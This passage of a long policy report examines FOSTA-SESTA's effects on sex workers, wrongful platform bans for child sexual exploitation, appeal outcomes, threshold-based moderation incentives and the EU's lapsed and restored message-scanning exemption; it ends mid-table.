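The study reports that 88.4% of the 344 people who had lost access to a platform then earned less, but this conflicts with its own counts. Only 269 of them answered the income question, and 227 of those (84.4%) reported a drop. The share of all 344 who lost income could therefore be anywhere from 66%, if none of the 75 who skipped the question did, to 87.8%, if all of them did. Most people who lost access did report losing income, and nearly a third of the 228 who answered a further question said their income had never recovered.

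Thirty-six participants said that a payment company had kept their money when it closed their account, and only 14 of them had recovered it.

### Differences by race, gender and disability

The researchers expected people of colour, trans and nonbinary people and disabled people to lose more. Their results were mixed.

| Reported experience | Race | Gender | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever lost access to a platform | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
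| Income fell afterwards | No significant difference | No significant difference | 69% of disabled people, 88% of others |
| Felt anxious, watched or less safe afterwards | More common among people of colour who were not Black | More common in a mixed group that included nonbinary people and trans men | No significant difference |

Only about 92 participants were disabled, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of several percentage points between the shares of disabled and other participants who lost access. The survey also used broad groups. It combined Asian, Hispanic and multiracial people into one race category, whose members felt less safe overall but may have had quite different experiences.

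The income result for disabled people was the opposite of what the researchers predicted. They suggest that disabled sex workers may have had less income to lose, since more than half earned under $35,000. A yes-or-no question about whether income fell also doesn't measure hardship. Losing $50 a week could be more serious for someone on a very low income than losing $300 for a better-paid colleague.

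The safety measure is mostly based on how people felt. Of the 270 people who described what happened after they lost access, 35% felt anxious about their online activity, 30% felt watched and 23% felt less safe. These are serious complaints from people who may fear arrest, but they don't show how many people were assaulted.

Some campaigners claim larger inequalities. Fight for the Future (2025), a digital-rights group, writes that "40% of people of color are more likely to experience unstable housing", citing a 2022 survey by the sex-worker organisation COYOTE RI. This could mean that 40% of people of colour had unstable housing or that their risk was 40% higher, and it gives no comparison group. The claim may be right, but the figure is too unclear to establish it.

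### Before and after

Surveys like these are good evidence of how a site's closure hurts individual sex workers. If a woman got most of her bookings through one site and they stopped the day it closed, she can tell why without a control group. Her account can also reveal a harm that researchers hadn't thought to measure, such as losing a shared list of violent clients.

The surveys are much weaker evidence of the total effect. Respondents to the 2020 survey described what had changed since Backpage closed and FOSTA passed, so the results can't separate the effects of those two events from each other or from other changes in the same period. The people who volunteered may again have been those worst affected, and people who had left sex work or lost their internet access would have been harder to reach. The pandemic and respondents' imperfect memories of the previous five years also complicate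 the 2023 survey's results.

It would help to survey sex workers in cities where most had advertised on Backpage and compare them with sex workers in similar cities where few had.

| | Assaults per 1,000 sex workers before | Assaults per 1,000 after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities that relied on Backpage | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Cities that hardly used it | 40 | 52 | +12 |

After Backpage closed, assaults rose by 20 per 1,000 people in the first group of cities and by 12 in cities where Backpage had hardly mattered. The difference, eight per 1,000, is the estimated effect of the closure. A before-and-after study of the first group alone would have put it at 20. Economists call the comparison between the two groups difference-in-differences. It works only if assaults in both groups would have changed by the same amount if Backpage had stayed open, which researchers can partly check by looking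 at earlier years.

This comparison is difficult because police records rarely identify victims as sex workers, and many sex workers avoid the police. Researchers could count all murders of women instead, but most victims would have no connection with sex work, which could hide a real effect. Even a perfect comparison would mainly measure the loss of Backpage, because FOSTA applied in every city at once.

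Surveys of sex workers also can't show what happened to trafficking. The study of 440 people calls for repeal partly because FOSTA "does not prevent trafficking", but it didn't measure how common trafficking was before or after the law. Its evidence on lost income supports the narrower claim that losing platforms harmed many adults whom the law was not meant to punish.

### A narrower law, five years later

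The Woodhull Freedom Foundation, Human Rights Watch, the Internet Archive, the activist Alex Andrews and the massage therapist Koszyk challenged FOSTA in June 2018. They argued that it violated the constitutional right to free speech because its phrase "promote or facilitate" could cover almost anything that made sex work easier. Andrews ran a website where sex workers shared safety warnings and information about payment services, and feared prosecution for it.

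A trial court dismissed the case because it thought the plaintiffs had no standing to sue. An appeals court revived it in 2020, but the plaintiffs lost in the trial court in 2022 and on appeal in July 2023.

The 2023 ruling upheld the law by reading it narrowly. Millett held that "promote or facilitate" means to aid or abet the prostitution of a particular person. On that reading, the new crime doesn't cover general arguments for legalising sex work, general advice on avoiding abuse, or the Internet Archive's preservation of old web pages.

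EFF, a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, called the ruling a significant improvement but warned that many questions remained. The ruling gives little reassurance to anyone running an advertising site for consenting escorts, because finding customers for a sex worker is a standard legal example of promoting prostitution. It also came five years after Craigslist closed its personals. The court had thought in 2020 that striking down FOSTA would probably bring such advertisements back, but it never struck the law down.

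### Survivors in court

Courts have also limited the part of FOSTA that was meant to help survivors. A survivor suing most businesses has to prove that the business knew, or should have known, that it was profiting from trafficking. A motel might lose such a case because its staff ignored obvious signs. But the Ninth Circuit lets survivors overcome a website's immunity only if they prove that the site actually knew about the trafficking and actively furthered it. The court set out this test in a 2022 case against Reddit, and survivors have since lost similar cases against Grindr and Twitter.

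The Ninth Circuit applied the test to pornography sites in *Doe v. WebGroup Czech Republic* (2026). The plaintiff, a victim of child sex trafficking, said that videos of her abuse had appeared on XVideos. She had asked its operators to remove them since at least 2017, and alleged that they had shared revenue with the channel that posted them. Two of the three judges ruled against her. In their view, she had not told the company about the trafficking until her lawyer wrote in 2020, when it took the videos down, and she had not alleged that the channel itself had trafficked her.

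The third judge, Fitzwater, would have let her trafficking claim proceed. He argued that distributing the videos made the abuse commercial, and that sharing revenue with the channel was active participation, unlike merely hosting a user's post. That distinction seems right, because a company that pays an uploader is more closely tied to the abuse than one that overlooks a bad post among millions. The ruling isn't binding on later courts, and it concerned only whether her allegations were enough, not whether they were true.

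However, in 2024 another appeals court let survivors sue the software company Salesforce for selling business services to a firm that it allegedly knew, or should have known, was involved in sex trafficking. But for ordinary platforms, the Ninth Circuit's test means that FOSTA punishes much less than companies removed out of caution. The test could also discourage platforms from reviewing content closely, since a platform that reviews a video may gain the knowledge that a survivor must prove it had.

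### The proposed federal study

In December 2024, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of Congress reintroduced the SAFE SEX Workers Study Act, which would order the health and justice departments to study FOSTA's effects nationwide and report within a year. The study would cover sex workers' health and safety, differences between groups such as LGBTQ people and ethnic minorities, and the law's effect on trafficking investigations. The lawmakers' summary, *SAFE SEX Workers Study Act*, calls the existing evidence "early findings".

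Reason (2024) called the bill mostly symbolic, because only days remained in that Congress and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one. The lawmakers also asked the two departments to do the research voluntarily. A study begun now couldn't establish a proper baseline from before April 2018, but the departments could still examine case files to see how long investigators took to find victims before and after Backpage closed.

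## What happens to people wrongly accused of child sexual exploitation?

A platform that wrongly bans someone for child sexual exploitation accuses them of a serious crime and may pass the accusation to the police. The person can also lose income and contacts, as sex workers often did when they lost accounts after FOSTA.

### More than a lost post

For most violations, Meta removes the post and may give the account a strike, which counts towards later penalties. For child sexual exploitation, it may disable the account after a single violation, according to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*. A parent wrongly accused of it can therefore lose an account with ten years of family pictures, whereas a pole dancer wrongly flagged for another violation would lose one photograph.

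A ban on one account can also lead to bans on linked accounts. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes the case of Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin. In May 2026, he found that Instagram had disabled the accounts of his podcast on queer and migrant life and of his equipment rental for queer and trans artists. Meta had already disabled his linked Facebook account without giving him a specific reason. Banning linked accounts makes sense against a real offender, who could otherwise continue from a second account, but it means that a wrongly accused user can lose several accounts because of one mistake.

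The possibility of a police investigation is worse. Meta's rule also covers lawful pictures that the company has no duty to report, so it doesn't always report the users it bans. A banned user may spend months wondering whether they were reported.

### A father in San Francisco

In February 2021, a father called Mark photographed a swelling on his toddler's groin to keep track of it. His wife called their health care provider, and a nurse told her to send photographs for the doctor to look at before a video consultation. The doctor diagnosed the problem from them and prescribed antibiotics. Mark's phone also copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier built to find previously unseen abuse images flagged them. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) explains that a Google moderator would then have checked the photographs before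 the company reported Mark to the CyberTipline.

Two days after taking the pictures, Mark learned that Google had disabled his account over "harmful content" that "might be illegal". He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. His phone contract was also with Google, so he lost his number and could no longer receive the security codes he needed to log in to other services.

Mark had once worked on a similar moderation tool at a large technology company and assumed that a human reviewer would soon correct the mistake. He explained his son's infection in an appeal. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no reason.

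Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police were searching Mark's data. Their warrants covered everything in his Google account, including his location history, internet searches and messages. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" and tried to contact Mark, but his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark found out about the investigation from a letter in December. He sent Google the police report with a second appeal, which also failed.

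Google eventually told the newspaper its reasons. Its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and a wider search of the account had found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember the video and could no longer watch it, but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. He could have explained this in his appeal if Google had told him about the video.

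A day after Google flagged Mark, it flagged a second father, Cassio, in Houston. Cassio had photographed his son's infection at a paediatrician's request, and the police cleared him once he showed them his messages with the doctor. Neither man got his account back, according to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices*, though one recovered some of his data from the police. A mother in Colorado regained her Google account after four months.

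EFF blames both Google's software and its staff for the accusations against the two fathers. The software is easier to excuse, because nothing in Mark's photographs showed that a worried parent had taken them for medical reasons. The reporter, Kashmir Hill, saw the photographs and found the decision to flag them understandable, because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. Google's refusal to restore Mark's account is much harder to defend, since the company had his explanation by his first appeal and the police's conclusion by his second.

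Statistics about rescued children can include the children of wrongly accused parents. The CyberTipline said that in 2021 it had alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, a total that included both fathers' sons.

### The bans on Facebook and Instagram

In 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them. Many said Meta had accused them of child sexual exploitation, though others had lost accounts under rules on cybersecurity or account integrity. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases.

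A 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC calls Lucia, lost her account for just over two weeks. Meta didn't tell her which post had broken the rule. She wondered whether it was a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because she thought they looked younger. Meta restored the account about seven hours after the BBC asked about it.

A former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and upheld the ban. At the end of July, Instagram restored the account and apologised for getting it wrong. Then, hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, Instagram banned him again, and Facebook banned him for the first time. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but not his Instagram account.

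Some people lost much of their business. Felicia Chalikias, who ran a spray-tanning company in Canada, told CTV News that she had lost half her clients since Meta disabled her accounts under its child exploitation policy. She said no child had ever appeared on them. WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation* found similar complaints from Taiwan and New York in US Federal Trade Commission files.

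Users sometimes recovered their accounts without a journalist's help. Meta disabled a mother's accounts after flagging a page about her son's soccer team, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'*. She appealed through the app and got them back in three days. Meta then disabled them a second time, so restoring an account evidently doesn't stop the same system from flagging it again. Her second appeal also worked.

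Meta admitted in June 2025 that it had wrongly banned some Facebook Groups, but denied a wider problem on Facebook or Instagram. It often reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases, which suggests that some were clear mistakes. However, the BBC may have raised the most convincing cases, and Meta may have restored some accounts just to avoid bad publicity, so the reversals don't show how many of the other complaints were justified.

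### When a hacker causes the ban

Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group named after the US holiday marking the end of slavery, for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material, although she said her content was family friendly. Hackers had taken over the accounts, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on reporting by The New York Times.

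Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. Meta said its older moderation tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about, including hers. It also said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff.

A better image classifier might not have helped Rodney. If the hackers posted abuse material, the software classified it correctly, and Meta's mistake was to hold Rodney responsible. To avoid that mistake, a reviewer would need to check whether someone had recently logged in from a new device or changed the password. Account theft is common enough to justify the effort. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

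### How many people, and who are they?

Nobody outside the companies knows how many people they have wrongly banned for child exploitation. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals, but a signature doesn't prove a wrongful ban, and many of the bans had nothing to do with children. Meta announced in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images relating to children. A 1% error rate would mean 6,350 wrongful removals, but the true rate could be much lower or higher.

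Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. Based on how much Google scans, EFF guesses that the company may have falsely accused hundreds or thousands of people. EFF also cites LinkedIn, which reported 75 accounts to EU authorities in the second half of 2021 after matching their files with known CSAM. Manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 cases. This is worrying, but 75 accounts on a professional networking site are a poor basis for estimating errors elsewhere.

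Some people who share real abuse material have no sexual interest in children. Some German parents, for example, forwarded an image to warn others. In a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported for alleged CSAM, 75% had shared the images for reasons such as outrage or poor humour.

There is no evidence yet that marginalised users are over-represented among people wrongly banned for child exploitation. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta's bans often affect queer and progressive accounts, but gives no figures, and Meta gave the Berlin journalist no specific reason. In the Spokesman-Recorder's *When Meta Deletes You* (2026), a columnist describes losing Instagram and Threads accounts over a rule on depicting children, but such cases can't show which groups lose accounts most often. The people who contacted the BBC chose to come forward, so they may not be representative either.

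False accusations may harm some people more than others, even if the error rate is the same for everyone. EFF points out that a false report could be especially dangerous for LGBT parents in places where the police are hostile to them. A search can also expose matters unrelated to children. Police who find nothing abusive in a gay man's messages may still learn that he is gay, which could lead to prosecution in some countries.

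### Appealing to the company

Anyone who wants an account back normally has to appeal first to the company that disabled it. Google reviews an appeal over child exploitation up to twice. For the second review, the user can add information, and a person at Google reconsiders the case. Google closes any further appeals. Under this limit, Mark would have no appeal left after sending in the police report.

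Meta said in March 2026 that people would play a central role in its most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. Ströbele Romero asked whether this guaranteed that a person would review each appeal, but Meta didn't answer. Users have told the Oversight Board that Meta rejected their appeals within moments, which would leave little time for a person to read them. But a human reviewer upheld the ban on Ryan that Instagram later apologised for, so human review alone isn't enough to prevent wrongful bans.

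The European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) contains some of the few published figures on these appeals. Meta's figures cover pieces of content it treated as CSAM, while Google's and Yubo's cover suspended accounts.

| Company | Successful appeals, 2023 | Successful appeals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About 11,600 of 254,500 (4.6%) | About 1,800 of 76,900 (2.3%) |
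| Google | 10 of 297 (3.4%) | 19 of 216 (8.8%) |
| Yubo | About 50 of 1,159 (4.3%) | 0 of 31 |

Users succeed much more often when they appeal against other kinds of decision. Pingen (2026) reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally.

A low success rate for appeals could mean that nearly all the original decisions were right, or that the reviewers repeated the original mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and a company sides with 50 of them, a success rate of 5%. Those 50 may have been the only innocent people. But the rate would be the same if 500 were innocent and reviewers, looking at the same pictures with the same instructions, recognised only one in ten. In that case, 450 innocent people would stay banned.

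Appeals over CSAM can be expected to succeed less often than appeals over nudity, for example, because many of the flagged files are copies of images that analysts have already confirmed, and an offender loses nothing by appealing. But reviewers may also reject doubtful appeals because they are afraid of letting an abuser back onto the platform. Readers can't tell from the published figures how much each explanation matters, but independent reviewers could find out by re-examining a random sample of rejected appeals, including any evidence the users supplied.

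### The Oversight Board's first account case

If Meta rejects a user's appeal against an account ban, the user can't take it to the Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals only about individual posts. The Board reviewed an account ban for the first time in 2026, but only because Meta referred the case.

The case was about threats against a journalist, not a false accusation of child exploitation. Meta had disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers after it posted two pictures of her with a bullseye over her face. In June 2026, the Board upheld the ban because of these threats, and criticised Meta for leaving them up until the journalist complained to employees she knew.

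The Board had invited public comments and received more than 750 that met its terms. Many came from users who said that Meta had banned them for child exploitation and that they had never posted anything related to it. The Board couldn't check these complaints or restore the accounts, but it responded with general principles. It said companies should tell banned users which rule they broke and whether automation played a part, and let them answer in writing. It added that an appeal isn't effective if it only runs the case through the same automated process again.

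The decision also shows how hard it is for users to predict a ban. Over the previous year, the account had broken several rules, including the one on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, but Meta hadn't disabled it. That rule covers a wide range of content, so the violation may have been minor. Still, a user banned after a first alleged violation can't tell why someone else got another chance. Meta's public explanations don't help much, since one page puts the threshold for a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another puts it at ten.

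The Board made no formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that the Board hopes to take more account cases but doesn't yet have a mandate to do so.

### Dispute bodies and courts

Users in the EU can also take their case to an independent dispute body under the Digital Services Act. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a year's work at one such body, which is free for users. The body asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension and checks whether that post broke the platform's rules.

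The Appeals Centre received more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts, but Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Appeals Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favour. Its decisions aren't binding, so the user may still not get the account back.

Across all platforms, the Appeals Centre reviewed fewer than 150 suspensions and disagreed with 35% of them. The rate could be quite different among the thousands it couldn't review, especially if platforms were more willing to send it posts that clearly broke the rules.

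Many people accused of child exploitation can't use this route either, because the Appeals Centre doesn't accept disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts. It could have rejected Rodney's case on both grounds even if she had lived in the EU.

Courts can order a platform to restore an account, but suing is expensive. Mark decided against it after a lawyer estimated it would cost about $7,000. According to the European Commission, no company reported any court complaints about its child abuse decisions in 2023 or 2024.

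The known court cases concern other kinds of ban, and the results vary by country:

- In Greece, a court issued a temporary injunction ordering Meta to restore a lawyer's accounts, which it had disabled without notice (Protothema's *Greek court orders Meta to reactivate user’s Facebook and Instagram accounts* (2025)).
- In Colombia, an adult performer whose account Meta had removed won a ruling that Meta had violated her rights. The Colombian Constitutional Court's *Esperanza Gòmez Silva* left any financial compensation to the civil courts.
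- In the United States, a federal court dismissed a $50 million lawsuit by the influencer Andrew Tate and his brother, finding that the law protected Meta's decision to remove their accounts (IBTimes UK's *Court Junks Andrew Tate's Lawsuit Against Meta* (2026)).

The artist Emma Shapiro began another case in July 2026 over the loss of her Instagram account and the archive of work on it (Dawson, 2026, *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account*). The Tate ruling would probably discourage an American parent in Mark's position, even though the accusations were very different.

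### Why companies explain so little

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. If a platform tells an offender which of 50 files it detected, the offender learns something about what it missed. The platform also can't send a flagged picture back as proof, because if the picture is CSAM, that would distribute it again. An early warning could also give an abuser time to destroy evidence or threaten a child before the police arrive.

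Disabling an account already warns its owner, which weakens the concern about early warnings. Google's notice linked Mark to a list of possible reasons that included child sexual abuse. A guilty person would have известно at once which reason applied, so only an innocent one had to guess. Any risk to the investigation had also passed by the time Mark sent Google the police report.

Users find it very hard to answer an accusation when the platform doesn't tell them which content prompted it. Lucia could only guess that it was a bikini picture, and Mark defended his medical photographs without knowing that Google also objected to a video. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, add that unexplained penalties cause resentment, which matters to platforms that depend on users to report real abuse.

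A platform could keep its detection methods secret and still tell the user which rule it applied, when the content appeared, and whether it was a photograph, a comment or a private message. It could also briefly describe a picture without sending it. An offender would learn a little from this, so it may sometimes be sensible to delay the explanation while police investigate. But a parent would know which picture to explain, and someone like Rodney could show that the post went up after she had lost control of her account.

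## How do laws change the errors that platforms choose to make?

A company that wrongly bans a parent usually loses one user, but if it leaves up real abuse, it may face fines, lawsuits and public outrage. Laws change how serious these consequences are, and therefore how sure a company has to be before it removes a post, bans an account or reports someone to the police.

### The threshold rule

Decision theory has a simple rule for such choices. Let p be the probability that a post is harmful, A the loss from removing a harmless post, and B the loss from leaving up a harmful one. Correct decisions carry no loss.

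- If the platform removes the post, its expected cost is (1 − p) × A.
- If the platform leaves the post up, its expected cost is p × B.

Removal is cheaper when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × A, which rearranges to:

p > A / (A + B)

If missing a harmful post is as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should remove posts that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful removal, the platform should remove posts that are more than 1% likely to be harmful, including a post that is 98% likely to be harmless.

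That would be absurd for a cabaret poster, but it is easier to defend for a picture that may show a child being raped, especially if the platform only hides the picture until a person has checked it. The right threshold also depends on what the platform does next. Hiding a father's photograph for an hour does him little harm, but reporting him to the police may do a great deal, so the same picture could justify hiding it but not reporting him.

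The rule needs a real probability, which a raw classifier score may not be.

### Whose costs count

A company that follows this rule will mostly count its own losses. In an invented example, wrongly removing an advertisement costs its author 90 units in lost bookings and the company 10 in handling complaints. Leaving up a harmful advertisement does 290 units of harm to victims and 10 to the company through bad publicity. A new law then fines the company 49,000 units for each harmful advertisement that the authorities discover. They discover 2% of those left up, so each one costs the company another 980 units on average.

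| Costs included | Wrongful removal (A) | Miss (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, without the fine | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| The company's, before the law | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| The company's, after the law | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The company's, if it must also compensate authors | 100 | 990 | 9% |

The company removed too little before the law, because it ignored most of the harm to victims, and removes too much after it. If 1,000 advertisements each have a 5% chance of being harmful, removing them all would cost 950 innocent authors and the company 95,000 units in total, while leaving them up would cost victims and the company 15,000. The company will still remove them, because removal costs it 9,500 and leaving them up costs it 49,500.

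FOSTA-SESTA put US platforms in this position, which helps explain why Craigslist closed its personals instead of sorting them.

### What the formula leaves out

Some of these harms are violations of rights, and people disagree about whether anyone may trade rights off at all. A court wouldn't let the police search every home in a city even if the expected benefit exceeded the expected annoyance. The formula also adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them. A threshold could minimise the total while sex educators lose posts every month and everyone else loses almost nothing.

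Scanning private messages intrudes on people's privacy even when the software correctly finds nothing, so the assumption that correct decisions do no harm is wrong here. The EU law that restored message scanning, the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), describes even voluntary scanning as an interference with the privacy of all users, not only those whom the software flags.

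No threshold removes the harm of searching innocent items. In 2024, Microsoft identified one item of CSAM for every 370,000 items it processed. If each search of an innocent item did harm worth a tenth of a cent, the searches needed to find one item of CSAM would do about $370 worth of harm. Many people would readily accept that much harm to stop a child's abuse. Someone who regards confidential communication as a right would reject the calculation whatever the figure.

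### A duty to report, but not to look

The US REPORT Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement to what companies must report to NCMEC. It also requires them to preserve the reported material for a year instead of 90 days. A company that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that, with lower limits for companies with fewer than 100 million monthly users.

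US law largely protects companies from lawsuits over reports, so they risk very little by making a mistaken one. Under the threshold rule, they should report even doubtful cases. Online platforms made only 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the year before the Act, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, and the number has since risen steeply. Some of the new reports may concern young-looking adult sex workers, but NCMEC doesn't publish how many.

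However, the law doesn't require companies to search for abuse. They must report it only once they know about it, so a company can avoid the fine by not looking. The reason for this gap is constitutional. If the government ordered the scanning, courts might treat it as a warrantless police search and exclude the evidence.

A company can report too much content while giving too little information about it, as Discord did. According to The Washington Times (2026), Discord sent NCMEC reports of child exploitation that actually showed adults or animal abuse, and its reports "frequently" lacked locations or account information. Fines for failing to report give companies a reason to send reports, but not necessarily ones the police can use. NCMEC said that Discord had reduced the irrelevant reports in 2026.

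### Forty-eight hours

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image and its known copies after receiving a valid request from the person shown, or from someone acting for them. The request must identify the image and include a signature, contact details and a statement that the person believes in good faith they didn't consent to its publication.

A platform that ignores a valid request risks a penalty of more than $50,000, but the Act protects it from being sued if it removes a lawful image in good faith. Suppose that wrongly removing a post costs the company $5, which is less than the cost of checking a doubtful request, and that refusing a valid request costs it $5,000 on average. Removing the post is then cheaper than refusing whenever the chance that the request is valid exceeds about 0.1%, so the company will remove almost anything it is asked to.

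The TAKE IT DOWN Act's short deadline is well justified because strangers can copy an intimate image thousands of times in a week. But someone who dislikes a sex worker could falsely claim to represent her and demand the removal of a video she published willingly. If the platform hashes the video, one false request could remove every copy. The Act lacks two safeguards found in US copyright law, which lets an uploader answer a removal request with a counter-notice and makes people liable for knowingly false claims.

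### Britain's rules on hash matching

Under the UK Online Safety Act, the regulator Ofcom publishes codes that describe how platforms can meet their duties. Since March 2025, its code on illegal content has recommended perceptual hash matching for CSAM on large platforms with at least a medium risk of such images, and on some smaller, riskier services such as file-sharing sites. A company can use other methods if it can show that they meet its duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

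Ofcom also addresses false positives in its code, where it tells companies to balance precision against recall, have people review a suitable proportion of matches, and get hashes from organisations with expertise in identifying CSAM. The hash-matching measure doesn't apply to private messages. These limits are sensible because matching known images is the most accurate form of detection and people have the weakest claim to privacy in public posts. But companies have much discretion over what proportion of matches is "suitable", and the possible fine for missing abuse is far more concrete than any penalty for removing a lawful picture.

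### Rights that make mistakes more expensive

The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, makes wrongful removals more expensive for platforms. A platform must explain each restriction, and it can't charge for complaints or leave them entirely to software. It also usually pays when a user goes to an independent dispute body. Breaking the Act can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

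For a single post, though, the effect is small because few users appeal. If 5% of wrongly restricted users complain, and each complaint costs the company 100 units, the average cost of a wrongful removal rises by only 5 units. In the example above, this would raise the company's threshold from 1% to about 1.5%. The right to an explanation matters more to the user, who may get the post back, than to the company's choice of threshold.

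The Act also gives companies a reason to remove content. They are generally not liable for illegal posts they don't know about, but they can lose that protection if they don't act quickly once they know. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how Germany's federal police, the BKA, accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography. The files were two lawful YouTube videos, and the BKA admitted its mistake only after a journalist asked. A company that receives such a notice has a strong reason to delete the file before checking it, particularly since checking it could mean looking at real abuse.

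### How Europe's scanning law lapsed and returned

The EU's longest argument about these errors concerns private messages. Its ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications, and since 21 December 2020 it has covered webmail and messaging apps. Companies therefore needed an exemption to keep scanning messages for abuse. Lawmakers passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026 while they negotiated a permanent law, which the European Commission had proposed in May 2022. Opponents call both laws "chat control".

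In December 2025, the Commission asked to extend the exemption by two years. The European Parliament voted 458 to 103 on 11 March 2026 to accept the extension with limits (Agence Europe, *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation*). The Council, which represents national governments, wanted the extension without changes, and talks between the two collapsed on 16 March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026). Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March (European Parliament, *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive*, 2026), and the exemption expired.

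The Council brought the extension back on 2 July as a new regulation. At this second stage, EU treaty rules require a majority of all members of Parliament, not just of those voting, to reject or amend the Council's text. Parliament has 720 seats, so this takes 361 votes, more than the 311 that defeated the extension in March. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, credits Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, with the manoeuvre that got it through.

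Parliament did have enough votes to exclude encrypted messages. Members had tabled 31 amendments, and the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) lists the few that passed on 9 July. The exemption doesn't apply to messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out client-side scanning too, in which software on the user's phone checks a message before encrypting it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain outside the scanning regime.

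The result is Regulation 2026/1881, dated 24 July and published on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). It took effect on 31 July and applies until 3 April 2028.

The regulation contains several safeguards against errors:

- A person must confirm suspected new CSAM or grooming before the company reports it.
- Companies must use the least intrusive technology available and consult a data protection authority about it.
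- They must tell users whose accounts they block how to complain, including to a court.
- They must delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months.
- They must publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, on a standard form.

Known images don't need human confirmation, so a mistake on a hash list could still send an innocent person's name to the police.

### Reports during the gap

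Child-protection groups expected serious damage. ECLAG (2026), a coalition of more than 80 organisations, called the lapse an irresponsible step backwards. Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern, and Agence Europe ran the headline *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*. They had reason to worry, because reports concerning the EU fell by about 58% during the first gap, which began in December 2020, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026).

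The exemption concerns only messages and email. The ban never covered public posts, so companies could keep scanning them. Some warnings overstated what had changed. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) said that companies would no longer be able to detect CSAM "on their platforms".

The German data don't show a collapse in tips. In June, Meister reported that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 a month. The monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000, and a 58% fall would have left 7,200. A smaller drop is possible, since "more than 10,000" is imprecise and the number may already have been falling before April.

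Several factors may explain why this gap had less effect than the first. Facebook, by far the largest source of reports, stopped scanning European messages in the first gap. Meta has since encrypted many of its private chats, so there was less scanning to stop. Many tips also come from services that never needed the exemption, and some companies may have kept scanning. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) notes that Google, LinkedIn, Snapchat, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had jointly urged lawmakers to let established detection tools continue.

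Tip counts can't show how much the exemption helps children. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* includes a claim that up to 80% of criminal investigations into child sexual abuse begin with companies' reports of images and videos. Even if that figure is right, it includes investigations that began with reports about public posts and stored files, so it doesn't show how many depend on scanning messages.

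### Everyone's messages or suspects' messages

In the dispute over the permanent law, the Council wants more scanning than Parliament does, but wants it to be voluntary. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, explains that the Council would let companies scan all users, while Parliament would force them to scan suspects.

| | Whose messages | What companies may look for | Who decides |
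|---|---|---|---|
| Council | Any user's | Known images, and for many governments also new images and grooming | The company |
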